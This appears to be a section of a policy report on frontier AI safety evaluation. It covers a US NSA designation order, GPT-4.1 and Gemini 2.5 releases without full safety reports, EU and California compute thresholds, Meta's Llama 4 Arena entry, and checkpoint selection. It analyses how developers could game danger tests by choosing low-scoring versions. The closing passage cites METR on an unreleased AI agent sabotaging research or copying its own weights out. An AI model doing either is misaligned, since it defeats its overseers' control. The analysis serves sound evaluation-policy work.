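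The order doesn't require a developer to add safeguards or delay release when the NSA designates its model, whereas OpenAI's own Critical threshold does require safeguards. The government measures the capability, but the company's own safety framework still mostly determines how it responds. Developers therefore have less reason to avoid a high score than European carmakers had once their results could lead to fines.

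### What moves to the government

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that developers have no say in the designation itself: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (Breaking Defense, 2026). This is truer of released models than of unreleased ones, because the NSA can obtain a model that is on the market but can hardly score one that its developer has not shared. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model got the label, and the order creates no procedure for contesting the label.

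*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models by it. The federation argues that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres don't depend on money from developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money, but considers both manageable.

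Such centres might well catch technical errors. But they would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The NSA also wants to use these models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models" and intends to use that access. Defense One cites reporting that the agency already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos, partly to see how well the model can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A designation brings a request for early access to the kind of model the NSA would find most useful, so the agency may have a reason to set the threshold low. The order calls for limits on how the government uses submitted models, but any limits in the framework are not public. Nobody outside the process can tell whether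 the threshold is too low or too high.

US Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been told to stop publishing its test results. If the reports are right, outsiders have lost one set of government figures to compare with the developers' own.

### The case for a secret test

Secrecy does avoid a problem with the European car test, where carmakers knew the driving cycle in advance. A developer that has never seen the tasks cannot train a model to fail or refuse those particular ones. It also can't inflate the score by accident, as OpenAI feared it had with ExploitBench, whose flaws were public. NIST has taken a similar approach to civilian tests, with a platform that grades models using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

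Hiding the threshold also helps. In the invented example of developers A and B, A used its open choices to score 49 when the threshold was 50. A developer that didn't know the threshold would need a much lower score to be confident of staying under it.

This protection probably weakens with use. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and could presumably ask again about the next version. After a few answers, it would know roughly where the threshold for coverage is. If the government tested a model through the developer's service, the developer might also see the tasks in its logs, though the reported security rules may prevent this.

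Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to notice. OpenAI's staff discovered by reading the transcripts that its protein-binding test gave away the answer. If a classified task has a similar defect, the people who know the model best may never see it. The federation's proposed research centres would be most useful here, since their staff could inspect the tasks without making them public.

These arguments apply to the benchmark and its threshold, but much less to the framework. Companies may have good reason to keep some of the framework's security arrangements private. But the federation wants NIST to publish a definition of "state of the art" and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and nobody could use either to train a model to beat the benchmark. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, lists basic matters that remained unclear in October: which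 models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could affect UK AISI, which needs access to American models for its own tests.

### Is it licensing in practice?

The legal argument for keeping the framework voluntary is simple. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and that the order cites none. A voluntary scheme could also begin within months, without waiting for Congress, and may be a step towards a compulsory one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark able to detect dangerous capabilities.

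Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States already has such a system. His evidence is mostly what the government did before the framework was finished. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and could not separate its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month.

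By then, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the company's own Critical cyber threshold, according to Fortune (2026). The restrictions ended in July. A White House official then denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given its approval, saying OpenAI didn't need it.

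Conner is right that the government can take a model off the market and that every developer now knows it. But this is weaker evidence that a company would suffer for declining a review. Commerce acted against Anthropic after researchers reported a way around a model's safeguards, when there was no framework to decline. A licensing system would normally forbid a release without permission. A developer that released a model today without the review would be taking a risk, but it would break no rule in the order.

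Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected to the export controls for a different reason: officials had acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The framework is an improvement by this standard because the order requires both, even if outsiders can't see them.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. The government is a large customer, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the partners in their early-access programmes. The White House calls this voluntary too, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed. Lawyers have also advised developers to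 consider allowing for the review in their release plans, for example in Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

For a large American developer, then, refusing is probably harder than the order suggests. This pressure works best on choices that officials can easily see. They will notice if a company declines, but may find it harder to tell whether the company could have submitted the model two weeks earlier or sent a stronger version. If the framework shifts developers' discretion, it will probably shift it towards such choices, and the secrecy around the reviews would make this hard for outsiders to detect.

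The pressure also depends on companies wanting something from Washington. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of some of the strongest Chinese models and have little reason to submit those models, and the framework reportedly excludes open models.

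## Releases that developers declared outside full assessment

A developer can also avoid a full assessment by deciding that a release doesn't need one, without refusing anyone access or giving away the model's weights. OpenAI decided this about GPT-4.1 in April 2025. About three weeks earlier, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model before publishing anything about its safety tests. These cases show how developers used their control over the scope of assessment when only voluntary promises limited it. They can't show that standardising tests shifts developers' discretion to other decisions, because no rule fixed either company's test method at the time.

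### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card on 14 April 2025, at first only for software developers building products on its models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that the model would not get a separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", meaning roughly that it was not among the most capable.

The description was defensible, because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1, which answers directly, on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April with a safety report. But GPT-4.1 was still more than a small update. OpenAI advertised it as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o at building websites, and paid graders preferred its sites 80% of the time. VentureBeat reports a gain of 21.4 percentage points over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a software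 engineering benchmark.

For its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, and the company pointed to two of its own documents. The first was its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised that week. The new version focuses on releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks existing safeguards don't cover. The second was a 2023 post that limited the company's promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

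These criteria can give different answers. A model some way behind the best could still be close to a threshold for dangerous capability, especially if the best model is already over it. The claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is enough to exempt it from full assessment under the 2023 post. Under the framework, OpenAI also needed some evidence about biology and cyberattacks, and it published none for this model.

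Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. He accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, and he thought it better for a company to remove a commitment than to leave it in place and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the change.

On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave all users a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini. It also opened a website with safety scores for its models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of whether it avoids unsafe answers, 0.86 on harder ones, and only 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The scores that VentureBeat lists measure how well the model refuses, follows instructions and gets facts right, but not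 how much it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack if it did not refuse.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller defence in a post quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to GPT-4.1*. He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations were different, though still substantial. This argument amounts to what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, with o3 as the comparison model.

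The argument is good if the comparison covers the relevant abilities. The Forum's example relies on biology benchmarks, whereas OpenAI mentioned only intelligence and benchmarks in general. The version for software developers also had a context window of up to a million tokens (pieces of text), and UK AISI lists longer context windows among the changes that may call for a new test. The comparison may well still have been sound, but outsiders could not check it.

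SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, set up a financial-advice chatbot and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic or allow misuse. But SplxAI had written the chatbot's instructions for GPT-4o, and it got better results after spending four or five hours rewriting them to follow OpenAI's advice. The test also could not replace a full assessment, because it measured how well the chatbot kept to its instructions, which is little evidence about biological weapons risks.

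### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google would have struggled to call Gemini 2.5 Pro a minor model. When the experimental version came out in late March 2025, it led Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* gives its rating as 1437, compared with 1406 for a version of GPT-4o. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

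Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, including tests for dangerous capabilities. The promise covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier, the same wording OpenAI used to explain its policy in April. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued that Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro put the model within that scope. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google had also promised to report its models' capabilities publicly and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing them.

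On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google also didn't say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

Google published a six-page model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April. The company called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" and based its defence on the stage of the release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises one detailed technical report per model family, after the models become generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) similarly describes a policy of publishing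 technical reports only on models that Google considers past the experimental stage.

Although Google called the model "experimental", the public could use it through two Google products, with some limits, and Google was also making it widely available to American college students. The label would not change the answers the model gave to someone looking for help with a pathogen.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the model card might be thin because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full release. He also worried that one report per model family would leave out fine-tuned versions for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

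A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, but it did not give dates, which the lawmakers had also asked for.

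The public record shows that Google reported late and OpenAI did not report, but it does not establish that either company skipped its tests. Google's statement of 2 April favours Bankston's second explanation, although "pre-release testing" could mean much less than a full assessment. For GPT-4.1, it is unclear which dangerous-capability tests OpenAI ran, if any. If a company had already run the tests, a duty to publish would have been a sufficient remedy. But until a company publishes something, outsiders cannot tell whether it skipped the tests or only failed to report them.

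### Thresholds in Europe and California

Europe and California now use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the European Commission that it isn't dangerous enough to qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee that the model will cross this threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

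California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the day it deploys the model. A smaller developer only has to publish basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the compute and revenue thresholds together are meant to catch the riskiest models without burdening small companies.

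Unlike a fixed method, SB 53 prescribes which models need a report but lets each large developer choose its own tests and thresholds. For a covered model, it would have ruled out Google's three-week delay. Under the law, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have argued that users of an experimental model were evaluating it, but this would be hard to defend for a product offered to students across the country. It would be harder to tell whether a preview for a few selected companies counts as deployment.

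OpenAI also couldn't have relied on o3 being better, because SB 53's coverage of a model doesn't depend on how it compares with others. But neither company disclosed the training compute of these two models, so outsiders can't be certain whether the law would have covered them.

Sources disagree even about how many models exceed California's line. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, a few models did. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the line several orders of magnitude above any current model. Carnegie is very likely right, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency* supports it by plotting estimates from the research group Epoch AI against the line. Still, it should be clear enough whether the law applies to any model that two well-informed institutions can agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as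 a Federal Standard* (2025) objects more generally that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### A model just under the line

What goes into the count matters a lot, as an invented example shows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 operations, or 1.8 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

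The company then uses distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student has 500 billion parameters and also trains on 30 trillion tokens, so its own training takes 0.9 × 10^26 operations.

| What happens to the student | Operations counted | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Counted on its own | 0.9 × 10^26 | No |
| The company adds 0.2 × 10^26 of fine-tuning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
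| Counted together with its teacher | 2.7 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Allowed 100 times as many tokens per answer | 0.9 × 10^26 | No |

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the company can't get below the compute threshold by relabelling the last part of training. But the law doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. The most natural reading is that the student counts as a new model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and needs no public report, however much it has learned from its teacher.

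The EU closes most of this gap. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a distilled model's total compute includes the compute used for the original model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that developers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic training data. A student model a tenth as large would need 0.9 × 10^25 operations for its own training, just under the EU's threshold, but including its teacher's compute would put it far over.

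Neither rule counts the compute used to run a model. The student needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^15 operations and one of 100,000 tokens takes 10^17. The longer answer may solve problems the shorter one can't, but the training count stays the same. OpenAI's 29-hour browser attack with GPT-6 Astra and its helper agents would not have added to that count either.

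A company with a teacher model covered by California's law is still a large frontier developer, and it must regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of its internal use of the teacher. But a company that trained only a student model, on outputs it bought from another company's model, would not be a frontier developer.

Some critics cited by Brookings fear that companies will deliberately stay just below 10^26 operations, or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue. This would be a real shift in where developers use their discretion, because a rule about scope would have changed how they build or sell models. It seems unlikely for the largest developers at present, because they are far over the revenue threshold and publishing a summary is a much smaller burden than giving up a better model. Developers would have more reason to do it if crossing the threshold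 brought a long outside assessment, and it would be hard to detect while training compute stays secret.

### Who should be covered

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. Under it, companies run and disclose their own risk management, and the state checks their claims.

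A release that the law doesn't cover produces no report, so the state learns nothing about whether it was right to exclude it. If the aim is to gather evidence, this is a problem separate from any risk the model poses. It is a reason to occasionally examine models just below the threshold, or distilled versions of models above it, even if most turn out to be harmless.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing SB 53 before passing it. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped models below the compute threshold. The law acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers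 can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department cannot change the definitions itself, whereas the European Commission can revise its own threshold.

The choice matters outside California too, since New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In November 2026, the Governor of California proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and place evaluators inside the companies. The bill would cover the student in the example above, but not one a tenth as large unless the teacher's compute were also counted. Mowshowitz strongly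 endorses the bill, provided that lawmakers fix its technical problems (*RTFB*, 2026).

### The cost of testing every release

Developers can fairly reply that someone has to decide which releases need a full assessment. GPT-4.1 came in three sizes, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers for the smallest would have taken a lot of time and probably revealed nothing. Fully testing minor releases would also occupy the few specialists needed to test the dangerous ones.

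Capability is the obvious criterion for deciding which models need a full test, but measuring it requires a test. Training compute avoids this problem because a developer knows it roughly before training starts. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as the best criterion for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

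The resources needed for full testing are a strong reason not to require it for every release, but a much weaker reason to skip a short screening with automated benchmarks. OpenAI could have run the same biology and cyber benchmarks on GPT-4.1 and o3 and published the scores side by side. If GPT-4.1 had scored clearly lower on all of them, few people would have asked for more testing. The same reasoning would not justify exempting Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks.

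Screening would also leave developers some discretion, because a company could choose easy benchmarks or give the new model poor tools. A rule could therefore specify the screening tasks even if it left the full assessment flexible.

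## Llama 4 and the choice of which version is tested

A developer that agrees to a test still chooses which version of its model to submit. In April 2025, Meta took second place in a public ranking of chatbots with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it never released. The released version came 32nd. Meta had little control over the rest of the test, since members of the public wrote the questions and judged the answers.

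### How the ranking works

The ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place in late March. Arena, then called LMArena, runs the site. Visitors write their own prompts, see two anonymous answers, and vote for one or declare a tie.

LMArena rates models with the Bradley-Terry method, a statistical technique also used in sports and video games, because counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Each model gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. Ignoring ties, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one 10 points ahead about 51%. Two models can be compared without facing each other, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

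### Two versions of Maverick

Meta published Maverick's weights on 5 April. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted the model's performance relative to its cost and, in the same sentence, cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". Meta thus disclosed that the tested version differed from the one people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its ranking suggested. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The 30-place drop probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models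 had nearly the same score.

Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one it entered in LMArena's ranking was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental". LMArena replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set the models up properly. Setup problems might explain some poor results in the first few days, but they do not explain why Meta had entered a different version in the ranking.

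Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also reports that LeCun had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have known this only second-hand.

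LMArena promised to change its rules, and by April 2026 it required developers who wanted a ranking before their model was public to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says Arena removes the model if the two differ. Any other model must already be public to be ranked. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick out of the ranking.

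Developers had been able to choose which version was tested all along, so Meta's choice of a special version looks like remaining latitude. There is also no earlier period without a fixed test to compare it with, so it would be wrong to conclude that Meta chose that version because it couldn't choose the questions. The 2026 policy also lets a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's question. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later wording of the policy, no longer mentions this. Both wordings let developers test several model versions in private before releasing one.

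### Picking the best of many versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this private testing in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combining several data sources that covered 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025, along with the models' answers to questions about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate image ranking.

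Models sometimes misidentify their own developer, so the counts may not be exact, but LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

A developer can gain from testing many versions even if none is better than the others. Suppose it tests several equally good versions, whose scores differ only because of luck in who voted and on what. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the higher of two scores exceeds the true score by *s*/√π on average, or about 0.56*s*. The average excess rises to 1.16*s* for the highest of five scores, 1.54*s* for the highest of ten and about 2*s* for the highest of 27.

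Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies that *s* was between 10 and 11. A developer keeping the better of the two scores would expect to gain about 6 points. In this test, it would have gained 8.5, half the difference between the copies. The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

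LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because when versions are equally good, a developer that can keep the higher score benefits from luck.

The two sides also disagree about how large the gain is. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although their summary gives about 100 points for only ten variants. LMArena responds that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

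Much of this disagreement is about what *s* includes. The best of 50 equally good versions should be about 2.25*s* above the average, so LMArena's 11 points imply an *s* of about 5, which is plausible for luck alone after 3,000 votes. The best of 20 should be about 1.87*s* above the average, so a gain of 50 points requires an *s* of about 27. The simulation must therefore assume that voters really do like some variants more than others. LMArena regards such gains as legitimate because the site has helped the developer find its best model. This is reasonable if the developer then releases that model. With Maverick, the developer released a different one, and new votes for the experimental version could not have corrected that.

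Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response on social media did not address the main point, which is that companies have a strong incentive to game the ranking if they can enter dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead decided in May 2025 to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes (LMArena, 2025). The 2026 policy marks a score as preliminary if the model was first tested anonymously, but Arena still gives the private results only to the developer.

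Private testing also shows developers what the test is like. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, when data from the site made up 70% of a model's fine-tuning material, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not measure success on the live site. But many dangerous capability tests are also fixed sets of questions, and a developer that runs them on checkpoint after checkpoint will get to know them well.

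### The same choice in a danger test

The Llama 4 case shows that the choice of version can change a result a great deal, and that a large company was willing to advertise a score from a model it hadn't released. The case isn't evidence of how often developers choose a convenient version for a dangerous capability test, or of whether Meta has ever done so, because the Arena ranking measures popularity, no safeguards depended on it, and Meta wanted a high score. It was also easy to detect, since anybody could download Maverick and LMArena could test it on the same site. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model's earlier checkpoints.

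Developers are usually tempted to seek a low score on a danger test, because a low score means fewer safeguards. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model scores 50 or more, and several equally capable versions of the model each have a true score of 53. Each measured score varies randomly around the true score, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Versions tested | Average distance of the lowest score below the true score | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one scores below 50 |
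|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 51.3 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 49.5 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 48.4 | 82% |
| 27 | 2.0*s* | 47.0 | 99% |

With ten versions, at least one would probably score under the threshold, although every version belongs above it. The developer could release that version and truthfully report its score. A rule like Arena's, requiring the tested and released models to be identical, would not prevent this. Testing the chosen version again would mostly solve the problem, because its expected score would still be 53. Publishing all ten results would also mostly solve it.

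The table probably overstates the effect of luck in practice. Checkpoints from one training run tend to fail the same questions, so their errors are not independent, and a developer can reduce this effect by giving each model more attempts. But checkpoints can also differ in real ability, which widens the range of scores a developer can choose from.

A developer could also do roughly the opposite of what Meta did and test a weaker version than it releases. A rule that the tested and released versions must be identical would stop this, but it would also rule out some of the most useful danger tests. Testers often prefer a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse, because safeguards can fail and thieves could remove them from stolen weights. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports results for both kinds of version. On questions about making biological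 threats, the versions OpenAI was about to launch refused every question on operational planning, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category. On a test about errors in laboratory protocols, the only version to beat the median expert's 42% was a helpful-only o3 with web access.

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company's handling of fine-tuned versions, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers should train versions to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and test those. A sensible rule would therefore require the tested version to be at least as capable as the released one, and ideally made from the same final weights.

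### Which checkpoints evaluators received

Outside evaluators have often received something other than the final model. In February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before release. It then tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. In its summary of that work, OpenAI did not say how much training separated these checkpoints from the launch versions.

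In April 2025, days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported complaints about OpenAI releasing models different from the ones it tested. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this "bad practice", according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI answered that the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

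The o3 system card partly supports OpenAI. It says the company tested intermediate checkpoints throughout training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates. It also says outside assessors, as a group, had access to early checkpoints and launch candidates. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to METR's work and to the slower tests, which an automated round can't repeat. Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI picked weak checkpoints to get lower scores.

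METR had better access in 2026, when it received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). But practice still varied that year. SecureBio's virology result for GPT-6 Astra came from a pre-release checkpoint, and because SecureBio also treated refusals differently, it is hard to tell whether using that checkpoint affected the score.

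### When an earlier checkpoint is good enough

Developers can have an innocent reason to test an earlier checkpoint, because training continues while the tests run. If METR had needed to wait for o3's final weights before starting its 15 days of work, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or accept a shorter test. Studies with human volunteers take even longer. Testing early also lets developers learn of a dangerous ability while they can still change their plans. A rule that counted only tests of the final weights could discourage developers from running the slow tests at all.

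It is harder to judge whether OpenAI's "nearly identical" is true in a given case. A developer could start by disclosing what it did to the model after the test. A last round of training that only changes the model's tone probably matters little for a helpful-only test. Further reinforcement learning on programming could matter a lot for a cyber test, even if it took only a few days.

The developer could then run the same automated tests on both versions, with the same tools and number of attempts, and publish both sets of scores. Small differences are hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good versions answer 350 questions, as many as in the virology test OpenAI gave o3, and on 15% of them one version is right and the other wrong. Their scores would differ by up to about 4 points in 95% of such comparisons. The final model may therefore be better even if the developer finds no significant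 difference. The developer should say in advance how large an increase it would accept, then show that the data rule out anything larger. A small increase matters little if the earlier checkpoint was far below the threshold in the slow tests, but if it was just below, that would be a reason to repeat those tests.

The automated tests also have to be hard enough to show an improvement, which they can't do if both versions score 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench. Their scores need to track results on the slow tests they stand in for, and a developer could check this on older models that have taken both. The Frontier Model Forum considers such methods still unreliable, which suggests that few developers can yet show that their scores do this. Until they can, it would be safer to repeat a few of the hardest slow tasks on the final model, especially those the earlier checkpoint nearly solved.

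Outsiders also need a way to confirm which checkpoint the developer tested. METR took a step towards this with GPT-5 by asking OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the capabilities it had measured were not misleading. A checklist is better than no statement, but it relies on the developer's word. Stronger proposals would have an outside assessor choose the checkpoint, or have the developer file a digital fingerprint of the weights.

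## Testing before release and the risks of earlier internal use

A developer can test exactly the weights it releases and still test too late, because its own staff usually start using a model before the public does. Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March, staff begin using it a week later, and the company plans to release it on 1 June. If a rule requires a test in the 30 days before release, staff can use the untested model for nearly eight weeks, and may use it to build its successor during that time. The rule also doesn't require any test of a model that the company never releases.

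### Why an unreleased model can be dangerous

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4.5 and o3, argues that an AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still on the developer's computers. Cars and toys mainly endanger the people who use them, so testing them before release makes sense. Someone could steal an AI model's weights, or an employee could misuse the model. An AI agent pursuing goals its developer didn't intend could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, perhaps even during training. METR compares AI development to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security rules apply long before anyone has a product.

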